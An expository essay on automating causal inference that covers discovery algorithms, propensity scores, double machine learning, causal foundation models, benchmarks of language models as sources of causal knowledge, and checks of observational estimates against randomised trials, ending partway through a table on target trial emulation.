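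Researchers have also tried to fill the gaps between experiments with predicted results. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that methods from the contest missed fewer effects when given a neural network's predictions for gene interventions that nobody had carried out. But Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, ran the predictions of four other networks through four discovery algorithms and found that the predictions made the recovery of gene networks worse.

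### Do newer algorithms or more rows help?

Some recent discovery algorithms are neural networks trained on huge numbers of simulated systems, in the hope that they will learn to recognise causal structure in general. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 algorithms on 1,200 simulated systems and on 13 real tables with published graphs. They used the F1 score, as in the competition on Dutch births, but applied it to the arrows in each graph instead of to predictions of who would have a child.

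PC averaged 0.29 on the simulated systems. A control program that put the variables in random order before fitting its formulas scored 0.24. Some of the trained networks did far better, but not always on real data:

| Network | Artificially generated systems | Real tables |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The ranking of methods on real tables is exactly the reverse of their ranking on simulated systems. The network introduced in *TabCausal* (2026) may score well on simulated systems because they resemble those it trained on. Even the ranking on real tables is unstable, since *TabCausal* ranked the network first on the same collection of tables.

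Li and colleagues also varied the number of rows in 100 simulated systems of 30 variables. FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Most of the other algorithms that improved also levelled off by about 2,000 rows, and two of the trained networks got worse between about 2,000 and 10,000 rows.

A study by Jonnalagedda and colleagues shows another limit. It followed 2,901 US firms over 31 quarters, with data on 71 kinds of corporate action, such as a change of management, and 11 items from the firms' accounts. Without seeing the data, three annotators judged which actions directly affect which items. The researchers then measured how often each method ranked an action and item the annotators had called directly linked above a pair they had not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

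For pairs that share the same action, the best discovery algorithm scored 0.70 and simple correlation scored 0.82. A rule that ignored the firms' data and used only how often the annotators had linked other actions to the same item scored 0.86. When the researchers compared pairs that share the same item, which removes this advantage, correlation scored 0.64 and no discovery algorithm scored above 0.58.

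The dataset has almost 90,000 rows, but 40 of the 71 actions were too rare for even a simple test to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The algorithms' poor scores may also reflect mistakes in the answer key, since the annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 pairs labelled direct. Giving a statistical test the annotators' list of other causes for each item should have made direct effects easier to pick out, but the test's score fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Either the list omits important causes or the data and the test were not good enough to separate the causes, and the results cannot show which.

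### Adjusting for everything on record

An analyst who wants to know the effect of one drug needs only a set of variables to adjust for, not the whole causal graph. Insurance databases contain thousands of codes for patients' diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, too many for a doctor to go through. In 2009 the epidemiologist Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues published the *high-dimensional propensity score*, a procedure that automatically selects adjustment variables from these codes.

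The analyst chooses a period before each patient's treatment began. From each type of record in that period, the program takes the 200 most common codes. It ranks them by how much bias each could cause and keeps the top 500 or so. From these it estimates every patient's probability of receiving the drug, called the *propensity score*, and compares treated and untreated patients with similar scores. Such patients have, on average, similar values of all the variables in the score, so matching on this one number adjusts for hundreds of variables.

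To rank a code, the program calculates how far it could distort the ratio between the two groups' risks:

(p₁(r − 1) + 1) / (p₀(r − 1) + 1)

Here p₁ is the share of treated patients with the code, p₀ is the share of untreated patients with it, and r is how many times more common the outcome is among patients who have the code. If 30 per cent of treated and 10 per cent of untreated patients have a code that doubles the risk of the outcome statistically, the result is 1.3 / 1.1, or about 1.18. The code alone could make a drug with no effect on the outcome appear to raise its risk by 18 per cent. A code unrelated to the outcome gives exactly 1, so the program ranks it last.

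Low birth weight would come near the top of such a list in a study of smoking and infant death. The procedure excludes birth weight only because it uses nothing recorded after the treatment began. This rule replaces the expert's knowledge that birth weight is not a confounder. The procedure also assumes that important confounders leave traces in the records. Frailty has no reliable code, for example, but frail patients are more likely to have a wheelchair or oxygen delivered to their home.

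Dates cannot rule out every variable that is harmful to adjust for. Suppose half of the variation in a drug's dose comes from doctors' habits, a quarter from patients' unrecorded frailty and a quarter from chance. If the analyst adjusts for which doctor each patient saw, frailty accounts for half of the remaining variation, and in a simple straight-line model the bias from frailty doubles. Doctors' habits are an instrument here, and Hernán lists instruments among the variables that experts should not adjust for when some confounders are missing. A program that ranks variables by their association with the outcome will tend to leave out a pure instrument, but hidden confounding can link an instrument to the outcome, so the program may still include it.

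Schneeweiss and colleagues tried the procedure on three drug studies. The variables the program chose gave estimates closer to those they expected from randomised trials than the investigators' own list did. A later approach skips the ranking and puts every recorded characteristic, often tens of thousands, into one formula for the probability of treatment, with a penalty that shrinks most of their weights to zero. In 2018 Yuxi Tian, Martijn Schuemie and Marc Suchard compared the two approaches by repeating two published studies. The penalised formula gave more similar groups of treated and untreated patients and left less bias, though results in simulations were mixed.

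They could measure bias without knowing the drugs' true effects because they used *negative controls*, outcomes that the treatment is not believed to affect. If an analysis finds that a blood-pressure drug prevents ingrown toenails, the analysis is probably biased. Suppose that researchers test 50 such outcomes, with these invented results. They measure effects as the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is 0 when there is no effect. The estimates average 0.10, and even without sampling error they would vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.15. The researchers then estimate that the drug raises the risk of a stroke by 30 per cent, which is 0.26 on this scale, with a standard error of 0.05. The usual test divides 0.26 by 0.05 and gets 5.2, which looks overwhelming. A test that allows for the bias found in the controls gives

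(0.26 − 0.10) / √(0.15² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.0

which is no evidence of an effect at all. An unlimited number of patients would bring the standard error down to zero and the result up to only about 1.1.

In 2014 Schuemie and colleagues applied this correction to the designs of three published drug-safety studies and concluded that most observational studies would find significant effects where none exist. Choosing negative controls also takes expert knowledge, since somebody has to know that the drug cannot affect toenails, but that is easier to know than all the reasons doctors prescribe the drug. The correction works only if confounding affects the controls in much the same way as the outcome of interest.

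Jonnalagedda and colleagues applied the same idea to their firms. They moved each firm's actions to dates at least five quarters away, which should have removed any real effect. A simple test of which actions were followed by changes in the accounts still scored 0.54 instead of the expected 0.50, so they judged each method by how far it exceeded a baseline of this kind.

### What double machine learning does and does not automate

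After an analyst has chosen which variables to adjust for, estimating a treatment's effect usually requires predicting both how likely each patient was to get the treatment and what outcome to expect. Statisticians call the functions that make these predictions *nuisance functions*, because they are needed only to estimate the effect. *Double machine learning*, which the economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues presented in 2018, lets flexible algorithms learn both functions from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to specify how the variables combine.

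In its basic version, one algorithm forecasts each patient's treatment T from the chosen variables, and another forecasts the outcome Y. Call the forecasts m and l. The estimated effect is

Σ (T − m)(Y − l) / Σ (T − m)²

where the sums run over all patients. The formula measures whether patients who got more treatment than expected also had worse outcomes than expected. To prevent the algorithms from simply memorising the patients, the analyst splits the data and forecasts each part with algorithms trained on the others.

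For the kidney patients, the algorithms would estimate that, of the patients with kidney damage, 80 per cent took the drug and 21 per cent died. Of the others, 20 per cent took it and 4.8 per cent died. The formula then gives −3 percentage points, the same result as the adjustment gave in the first story, where the damage came before the drug.

The main advantage of this formula is that it multiplies the errors in the two forecasts together, or squares them, before they affect the estimate. If each forecast is off by 0.1, the bias is around 0.01. Flexible algorithms often learn slowly, but if both errors shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of patients, their product shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root, as sampling error does. Large datasets can therefore replace an expert's guess about the shape of the formula almost completely.

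These methods do not choose the variables. In the second story about the kidney patients, the drug caused the damage and raised the risk of death by 7.8 points. Double machine learning would still return −3, with a narrow confidence interval if there were enough patients, because the records are the same in both stories.

The 2016 competition on low birth weight and IQ is a good test of this kind of automation, since the organisers had supplied every confounder. According to Hernán, the best methods modelled the outcome flexibly, whether or not they also modelled the treatment. Methods that modelled only the treatment were less precise, because they adjusted for variables that affected the treatment but not the outcome.

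### Networks that practise on simulated worlds

Stith and colleagues describe *causal foundation models*, neural networks that estimate causal effects in new datasets without further training. To train one, programmers write a generator that produces random causal systems, each with its own graph, formulas and noise. For each system, the generator produces a table of observational records, then sets the treatment to some value and records the outcome. The network learns to predict that outcome from the table. After training on a very large number of systems, it can make the same kind of prediction for a real table almost immediately.

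Training on generated systems is similar to how AlphaGo Zero learned, in that the generator provides the consequences of every intervention. But the generator also contains the causal assumptions, and nobody knows whether a hospital resembles the systems it generates, whereas the rules of Go are the same in training and in a real match.

Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Use What You Know*, demonstrate this with two variables, T and Y, where Y equals 0.25 × T plus random noise. From the records alone, it is impossible to tell whether T causes Y or Y causes T. If T causes Y, raising T by 1 raises Y by 0.25. If Y causes T, raising T does nothing to Y. A network that had trained on both kinds of system gave each an equal weight, so its average estimate of the effect is

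0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.125

which is wrong in both cases. More records would make the network surer of the 0.25 but would not change the weights. If the programmers had generated nine systems in which T causes Y for every one in which Y causes T, the network would have leaned strongly towards an effect, on the same data. In more complicated systems, the data can shift these weights to some extent, if the programmers' assumptions about typical causal mechanisms are right.

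CausalPFN was trained only on systems in which the records include every confounder, so it gives a definite answer, which is wrong if the records omit one. Do-PFN and similar networks were trained on many kinds of graph, and their answers are often vague because they give weight to systems that any expert would rule out. Changing the assumptions of either kind of network used to require retraining it.

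In a February 2026 paper, Reuter and colleagues instead let the user state what is known about the particular dataset. For each pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first causes the second, −1 if it does not, and 0 if nobody knows. The causes can be indirect, so a user can enter that smoking causes cancer without knowing the biological steps in between. Many of the −1 entries follow from dates alone, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. For the kidney patients, entering a single −1 for the drug causing the damage would exclude the second story.

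With this information, one general network matched networks that had been trained for specific causal structures, and even partial information improved its estimates substantially. The tests used simulated or partly simulated data, and the method assumes there are no hidden variables. Still, this is a useful way to divide the work, with the expert supplying a few facts about what can cause what and the network doing the estimation.

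In *CIDER-FM*, Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026) replace some of the expert's information with experiments on other variables. They prove that, with unlimited data, such experiments may narrow the range of effects consistent with the evidence but cannot widen it. In one example, adding 64 randomised observations of another variable to 256 observational ones sharpened the network's prediction more than adding 64 more observational ones. The network also did well at predicting the results of real experiments in the Causal Chambers.

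Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, cite evidence that these networks can do poorly on real medical records that differ from their training systems. Ma and Wolfinger's program chooses between several ways of estimating an effect by checking whether patients whom each method treats as similar also had similar outcomes. It had the best average rank on three standard benchmarks. But similar patients can have similar outcomes even when a confounder is missing, so the user still has to assume that none is missing.

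### Can a competition rank causal estimates?

Prediction improved quickly partly because researchers could compete on the same data and see who made the fewest errors. Hernán argues that causal inference from observational data cannot work this way. Contest organisers have to simulate the data to know the true effect, and they leave out problems that no method could solve from the data alone, as the organisers of the 2016 competition did.

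Hernán gives children dropping out as another source of bias, besides missing confounders and variables that cause bias when adjusted for. Suppose the organisers had removed every child without an IQ score, and that children were more likely to lack one if they had a low birth weight or a mother with a low IQ. Being in the dataset would then be a collider, and no contestant could have detected the resulting bias using the remaining children's records. Hernán compares researchers who look to such contests for practical advice to a farmer who asks a university how to get more milk and receives a solution that works only for a spherical cow in a vacuum.

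The gene experiments show that this argument has limits. Chevalley and colleagues ranked the contestants' graphs against held-back results of real interventions, rather than simulations or experts' answers. This in effect turned a causal question into a prediction contest. Physical machines such as the Causal Chambers allow the same kind of test. Where researchers can carry out hundreds of interventions, they can therefore use a contest to find the best method, even if the people who developed it know nothing about the subject.

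But these contests rank methods only on systems where someone has done the experiments. FoundCause led on simulated systems and did badly on real tables, so a win in one setting is weak evidence about another. A hospital database doesn't include hundreds of interventions that could be held back to test the methods. The closest substitute is to rank methods by their errors on negative controls, which are outcomes where the true effect is zero. Even then, the best-ranked method may do worse on the outcome of interest if doctors consider that outcome when prescribing and ignore the negative controls.

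## Can a language model supply the missing domain knowledge?

Discovery algorithms work on tables of numbers, and they could not determine from the kidney patients' table whether the drug caused the damage or the damage came first. A pharmacologist might know the answer from a textbook. Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including textbooks and articles from epidemiology, biology, economics and other sciences. Their training data may therefore contain expert knowledge rather than replace it.

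A language model may also offer a way around the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observational data cannot in general answer questions about interventions without added causal assumptions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out a "loop hole". Text is itself observational data, a record of what people have written, and some of it states causal assumptions. A model can therefore learn from purely observational data that a drug damages the kidneys, if enough people have written that it does.

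### Recalling a cause and inferring one

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of two variables, but no measurements, and asked which caused the other. The models were highly accurate. Other researchers then had language models produce whole causal graphs, and many concluded that the models did better than algorithms that infer graphs from data.

Zečević and colleagues explained such successes as repetition of the training text. For example, air gets colder as altitude increases. A researcher could learn that altitude is the cause by reading Wikipedia, or by collecting temperatures from many cities and mountains and running an algorithm that can infer the cause under suitable assumptions about the random variation. They conjectured that a language model gives the right causal answer only when its training text contained the fact. They could not prove this, because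 they would have had to find the relevant facts in the training text.

Cardiologists also learned most of what they know about aspirin by reading, so recall is not a defect in itself. An analyst of observational data needs it. In the last section, three causal graphs fitted the records of smoking, lighters and lung cancer equally well, and a person could choose between them by knowing what lighters are. If somebody replaced the column names with random letters, reasoning about the table could not identify the right graph. But recall cannot help with a relationship nobody has described, and a model learns false statements in the same way as true ones.

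### Comparisons with experts

Many early tests used graphs that the models had probably memorised. One is "Asia", a small textbook graph that connects smoking and a visit to Asia with lung disease and breathlessness. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested whether GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, could write out the arrows of several such graphs from memory. It reproduced Asia almost perfectly, but only two of the 15 arrows it gave for another graph were right, and it got none right for a third.

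*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) compared Asia with graphs that experts had published after the models' training ended. Amit Sharma, who worked with Kıcıman on the 2023 study, is a co-author. A GPT-4-generation model scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a similarly sized graph of Alzheimer's disease. But the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph had disagreed considerably, and the published version kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn, so a low score on it may partly reflect their uncertainty.

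Models also tend to report too many direct causes. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 models whether one variable directly causes another, for every pair in six published graphs. In the paper's example of an indirect link, exposure to a virus leads to a positive test only by causing infection. The models labelled 40.0 per cent of indirect links as direct causes. They also answered yes 36.0 per cent of the time when the question reversed cause and effect, and 28.2 per cent of the time for other pairs with no direct link. In more than 80 per cent of the wrong answers about indirect and reversed links, the model reported a confidence of at least 80 per cent.

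Reversed links do more harm than indirect ones because a reversed arrow can turn a mediator into a confounder, while an analyst using a network like the one Reuter and colleagues built can enter indirect causes without any problem. The 12 models were all publicly downloadable, and none was among the strongest available, so better models may make fewer of these mistakes. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) included a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and compared generated graphs with one drawn by experts. The language models' graphs had more of the true links than an algorithm found from data alone, but also more false ones.

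The same thing happens when researchers ask a language model only for a list of confounders. The Coronary Drug Project, a randomised trial that began in the 1960s, is an unusually good test. In its placebo group, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower among patients who took their pills regularly than among those who did not. A dummy pill should not prevent deaths, so nearly all of this difference must come from confounding. The original investigators' adjustment reduced it to 9.4 points, and epidemiologists later reduced it to 2.5 with better statistical methods and a better choice of confounders.

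Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked the leading models of the time about 172 variables from this trial. The models' training data evidently covered the trial, because when the researchers asked two models about its confounders, both placed the problem in the placebo group, which the question had not mentioned. But the models were only slightly more likely to pick variables the experts considered confounders than variables the experts had ruled out. With one way of asking, two of the three models labelled about 90 per cent of the variables as confounders.

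Later models find more of the right variables. In *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis*, presented in May 2026, Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk tested models against a list of 28 confounders from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named 89 per cent of them and Google's Gemini 3 named 43 per cent. Claude also included variables that IQWiG had deliberately excluded, such as the patient's insurance status, and its precision was only 43 per cent. The best result came from a system made by the researchers' own company. It searches regulatory documents, and it found 89 per cent of the confounders and named none of the excluded variables.

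Listing too many variables to adjust for is often harmless. If a hospital has plenty of records, adjusting for an irrelevant variable barely reduces the precision of the estimate. Adjusting for mediators, colliders or instruments can do harm, so the type of extra variables matters more than their share of the list.

In *CausalNHANES*, Gao, Lin and Hu (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, 20 control scenarios with no causal relationship. Every model reported a causal relationship in at least one of them. This is a strict test, because a model with a 5 per cent chance of error in each scenario would fail it about 64 per cent of the time. Still, all nine models would be unlikely to fail if errors were that rare.

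### When the names give nothing away

Researchers can rule out recall by inventing the variables. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models causal puzzles that 48 students had already solved. In each puzzle, two independent causes can produce the same effect. In some versions, the researchers replaced the variable names with random ten-character strings.

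When the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely, just as a heart patient who has the gene variant is less likely to be a smoker. The students lowered their estimates only a little, while most models lowered theirs much more. Most models also treated the two causes as independent when they had no information about the effect, which the students often failed to do. Irrelevant text in the question weakened the models' reasoning, but asking them to think step by step largely restored it.

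The models also kept more strictly to the causes given in the puzzle, while the students allowed for unmentioned ones. The models' approach is better for a puzzle, but in a hospital the unmentioned causes are often the biggest problem.

Leban, Saarinen and Sun's *CausalDS* (2026) is a harder test that also uses invented data. They generated random causal systems, had a language model write a story around each, and gave the story and a table of records to 12 AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on how easily water passes through their soil, which nobody has measured. Irrigation increases erosion, and the type of soil also affects erosion directly. The agent has to work out which variables it must not adjust for, or report that the records are not enough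 to answer the question. Here the soil is a hidden confounder and the subsidy is an instrument, and an instrument alone does not determine the average effect of irrigation across all farms.

Every agent worked out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. On questions with a right or wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 per cent on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90.4 per cent on a harder one, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4 per cent and the weakest agent 47.4 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues report that models a few years older failed at tests without real-world content. The systems were invented, so the agents cannot have recalled the answers, though they may have been applying rules from textbooks, as students of statistics do.

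The agents' most common reasoning error was to claim that a question could be answered from the records when it could not, usually in cases involving an instrument. Some models that were right about nearly every answerable question declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The agents' 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect less than 95 per cent of the time, mostly because they were too narrow. An analyst who relied on such an agent to study the kidney patients' records might get a precise answer to a question that cannot be answered from them.

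These results weaken the claim that language models can only repeat causal facts. They do not show that a model can discover causes in a table without help, because the stories stated which variables influenced which. The agents did well at the work that comes after somebody has supplied the causal structure.

### Carrying out a whole analysis

In a real study, an analyst also has to choose the design. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CausalVerify* with four common designs, including instrumental variables. They gave seven models 100 simulated datasets, each with a research question, and had them write the analysis code. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 15.5 per cent still failed. Most of these gave an estimate more than 50 per cent away from the reference answer, and the rest gave no usable estimate. With an allowed error of 10 per cent, 27.2 per cent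 failed. The share of the 100 datasets that each model analysed correctly ranged from 10 to 88 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then tested nine models on 23 real studies. For each study, a model read a description, committed to a design before seeing any data, and carried out that design on simulated data with the same structure as the study's. In 15.0 per cent of attempts, both the estimate and the standard error were right. When the researchers replaced the model's design with their own, the share rose to 51.5 per cent.

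The rise suggests that choosing the design is much of the difficulty, as Hernán and colleagues would expect. But the researchers' version also specified technical details, such as how to calculate the standard error and which records to leave out, so only part of the gain comes from causal knowledge. Nearly half of the attempts failed even with the right design. Some of the models tested were older, and current ones may do better.

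Agents that run their own experiments have similar trouble with planning. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu and Peng (2026) had agents find the causes of an outcome by choosing experiments within a budget. In systems with linear effects, the researchers traced 94.4 per cent of the errors they could explain to the choice of experiments and the rest to the conclusions the agents drew. Yet in many runs the agents had also stored observational data, and in 80 per cent of those runs they already had enough data to identify the causes but never did the necessary calculation.

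### Does this do without expertise?

A hospital that gets its causal graph from a language model no longer needs a cardiologist to draw it, but by Rogers's argument it still relies on what cardiologists have written. The model does let more people use that knowledge. A programmer with no medical training can now get a reasonable list of confounders for a well-studied drug in a few seconds, without asking an expert. Hernán and colleagues asked for expert causal knowledge, but did not specify that a person must provide it.

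Language models do less well on subjects that experts have written little about. Srivastava and colleagues tested one on a graph of bus delays in Sweden, a subject with far less literature than heart disease. The language model alone scored 0.31, while the PC algorithm, working from data, scored 0.57. When PC started from the language model's arrows, the score rose to 0.67, and it reached 0.70 when the researchers added a list of arrows that experts considered impossible. The combination also did better than either method alone on the Alzheimer's graph. Most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, so a language model may be able to fill in the familiar part of the graph, with data and specialists supplying the rest.

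A language model may repeat mistakes in the literature. Researchers wrongly adjusted for birth weight for decades, so the training text contains both the error and its correction. How often each appears depends on what researchers published, not on which is right. The text also contains experts' mistaken beliefs about particular genes.

New data can correct such beliefs, but not always quickly. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), five language models predicted numbers from a few examples with named variables. The names acted like the cardiologist's prior belief about how many patients return to hospital. As more examples contradicted what the names suggested, the predictions moved closer to the examples. But the weight of the names ranged from 0.17 in one engineering task to 1.00 in another, on soil strength, where the predictions followed the names even though all five examples contradicted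 them. More examples can eventually correct predictions like these, but if a model has the direction of cause and effect wrong, more observational records may fit the wrong direction just as well.

Somebody therefore has to check the causal assumptions, and relying on other models to do this is risky. In an early version of the *CausalVerify* test, models from two companies gave the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, so their agreement would have been misleading. Kumar and colleagues found that agreement between models predicted correctness somewhat better than a model's stated confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The answers in such tests may also depend on models. AI agents drafted the reference designs for *CausalVerify*, and one of the researchers then approved them. On the two newest studies, only models from the same family as those agents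 benefited from receiving the designs.

Some researchers make expert review part of the method. In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), a study of hospital quality, GPT-5-mini drafts a causal graph for each patient in several steps, and the researchers measure how much human experts agree with it. Experts don't have to draw every graph themselves, but they can still reject an arrow that makes no medical sense.

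Checking is harder when the model's reasons are false. In the multiple sclerosis test, the general-purpose models invented or misattributed 22 per cent of their references, so a reviewer would have had to look up every one. Missing variables are even harder to notice. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, prompted two older OpenAI models for causal graphs of the effect of statins on heart disease, a subject with a vast literature. The 15 graphs looked plausible, and 7 included six of the seven factors in a standard heart-risk score. None included race, the seventh factor, and a reviewer would have to know the subject to notice.

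## How close do estimates from large databases come to randomised trials?

Researchers can sometimes discover that an effect estimated from observational records is wrong, even without knowing what the analysis left out, by comparing it with the result of a randomised experiment on the same question. Chance decides who gets the treatment in the experiment, so its result contains sampling error but no confounding. If both studies are large and cover the same people and treatment, any wide gap between their results is mostly bias that the analyst failed to remove.

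### Advertising on Facebook

Online advertising should be a favourable setting for relying on data rather than expertise, because Facebook has detailed records on billions of users and nobody is an expert on which of them will buy a particular product. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) studied 15 Facebook campaigns that had each targeted between 2 million and 140 million people. Facebook had randomly divided the people in each campaign into a test group and a control group. The control group never saw the ads. People in the test group could see them only if they visited the site and the ad won an automatic auction for space on their screen. To imitate an advertiser who had run no experiment, the researchers ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ads with those who did not.

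One retailer's campaign targeted 25.5 million people. In the control group 0.033 per cent bought something online, and in the test group 0.045 per cent did. Only 37 per cent of the test group saw the ads, so the effect on those people was

(0.045 − 0.033) / 0.37 ≈ 0.03 percentage points

This is the same calculation as for the two doctors on duty, with random assignment as the instrument. Of the people who saw the ads, 0.079 per cent bought something, and about 0.046 per cent would have done so anyway. The ads therefore increased purchases by 73 per cent, an increase advertisers call the *lift*.

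People in the test group who did not see the ads bought at a rate of 0.025 per cent. An advertiser who compared this with the rate among people who saw the ads would conclude that the ads had increased purchases by 216 per cent, three times the real effect. (The paper prints 316 per cent, which is the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.) The comparison overstates the effect because people who spend more time on Facebook also tend to shop more online, and Facebook's software shows ads to the users it expects to buy.

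The researchers could adjust for age, gender, number of friends, type of phone, recent activity and dozens of facts about each user's neighbourhood. They also had the score Facebook uses to find people who resemble an advertiser's customers, which summarises thousands of aspects of a user's behaviour. Adjusting for age and gender alone gave an estimated lift of 222 per cent. With all the variables, five methods gave estimates between 37 and 100 per cent, and one of them, at 74 per cent, was almost exactly right. Without an experiment, an advertiser would not have known which of the five to believe.

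In a campaign aimed at 71 million people, the true lift was 2.4 per cent and the closest estimate was 1,306 per cent. Another campaign also had a true lift of 2.4 per cent, but most methods gave a negative estimate, as if the ads had reduced purchases. In half of the campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. The researchers also calculated how much a missing variable would have to explain to correct each error. For the campaign aimed at 71 million people, it would have to explain five to ten times as much as all the recorded variables together.

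A later study, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), used far more data and newer methods. It analysed 663 experiments, randomly selected from the large ones that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States over four months. The data had more than 5,000 variables, including Facebook's own estimate of how likely each person was to do what the advertiser wanted. The study tested double machine learning, which uses flexible algorithms to predict both the treatment and the outcome, and a method that compares people with similar propensity scores. The table gives the median lift for three groups of outcomes.

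| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page and other early steps | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a basket and similar steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In the version published in 2023, the typical gap between the double machine learning estimate and the experimental result was 115, 107 and 62 percentage points for the three groups. Double machine learning removed at least half of the bias for more than half of the outcomes, but for about one outcome in six its estimate was further from the truth than a comparison with no adjustment.

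Gordon and his co-authors attribute the errors to the data rather than the algorithms. Whether somebody sees an ad depends on who else is bidding at that moment and on predictions that Facebook keeps updating, and platforms do not usually store this information. Errors tended to be smaller in campaigns with more users, but they remained large. The researchers understood the auction well enough to identify the missing data, but this knowledge could not make up for it.

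Advertisers can also use experiments to train a model that predicts the effects of other campaigns. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) describes a model trained on 2,226 experiments at Meta to predict a campaign's true effect from its features. Its R² was 0.88 on campaigns left out of the training data. The usual industry method, which credits an ad with any purchase made within seven days of a click on it, had an R² of 0.19. Adjusting for some of the model's inputs, such as these clicks, would be wrong when estimating a single campaign's effect, because the ads cause them. These inputs are still useful for prediction because the model treats each campaign as one case and is trained on effects that the experiments measured.

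### Hormone therapy and the heart

The best-known disagreement in medicine between observational studies and a trial is over hormone therapy after the menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that prescriptions for the therapy in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. Doctors prescribed the hormones for hot flushes and bone loss, but many also hoped to prevent heart disease. A 1998 pooled analysis of the observational studies found that women taking oestrogen and progestin together had 34 per cent less coronary heart disease than other women.

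The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combination in a randomised trial with more than 16,000 women. Its organisers stopped this part of the trial early, in 2002, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The *hazard ratio* (the rate of an illness in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group) was 1.29 for coronary heart disease, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63, and 1.41 for stroke.

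Confounding probably explains part of the gap, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier to begin with. Many of the observational studies also compared women already taking hormones with women who were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 similar women do not. In each group, 100 women are vulnerable to heart attacks and the rest never have one. In the first year, 30 of the vulnerable women on hormones have a heart attack, compared with 10 in the other group. After that the hormones have no effect, and in the second year a tenth of the vulnerable women who have not yet had a heart attack have one, which is 7 women on hormones and 9 in the other group.

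| | Started hormones | Did not start |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in year 1 | 30 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Heart attacks in year 2 among women without an earlier one | 7 of 970 (0.72%) | 9 of 990 (0.91%) |
| Both years | 37 of 1,000 | 19 of 1,000 |

A study that begins in the second year and recruits women with no history of heart attacks will find a 21 per cent lower risk among hormone users, even though hormones nearly doubled the number of heart attacks. The study misses the early harm and includes only the hormone users who escaped it, so their lower risk looks like a benefit of the hormones.

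In 2008 Hernán and other epidemiologists reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running observational study of American nurses, as if it were a series of trials. At each round of questionnaires, they compared women who started hormones with women who did not, including only those who had not recently used them. They kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped, as the analysts of a trial would. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18) and 1.42 over the first two years (0.92 to 2.20). The apparent protection had almost disappeared.

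The women's ages explained some of the remaining difference. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, while women outside trials usually start around menopause. In the reanalysis, the hazard ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. Both uncertainty ranges included 1, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

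The disagreement persisted in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covers research published from 2000 to 2019. Observational studies found about 21 per cent fewer heart attacks among hormone users, while randomised trials found 14 per cent more strokes. Both found more blood clots in the veins.

Hernán and colleagues blame the original mistake on analyses that ignored basic causal principles. The researchers who made it had enough medical knowledge, and many had spent their careers studying heart disease or women's health, but they needed a better way to turn that knowledge into a study design.

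### Designing the trial that nobody ran

In *target trial emulation*, the analyst writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitates each part of it as closely as the records allow. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* lists the parts. The table shows them with the knowledge each one mainly requires.

| Part of the protocol | What the analyst decides | Main knowledge needed |
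|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who could have joined the trial | Clinical |
| Treatment strategies | What each group would take, how much and for how long | Clinical |
| Assignment | Which variables to adjust for, since chance did not assign the treatment | Clinical |
| Follow-up | When counting starts and ends | Methods |
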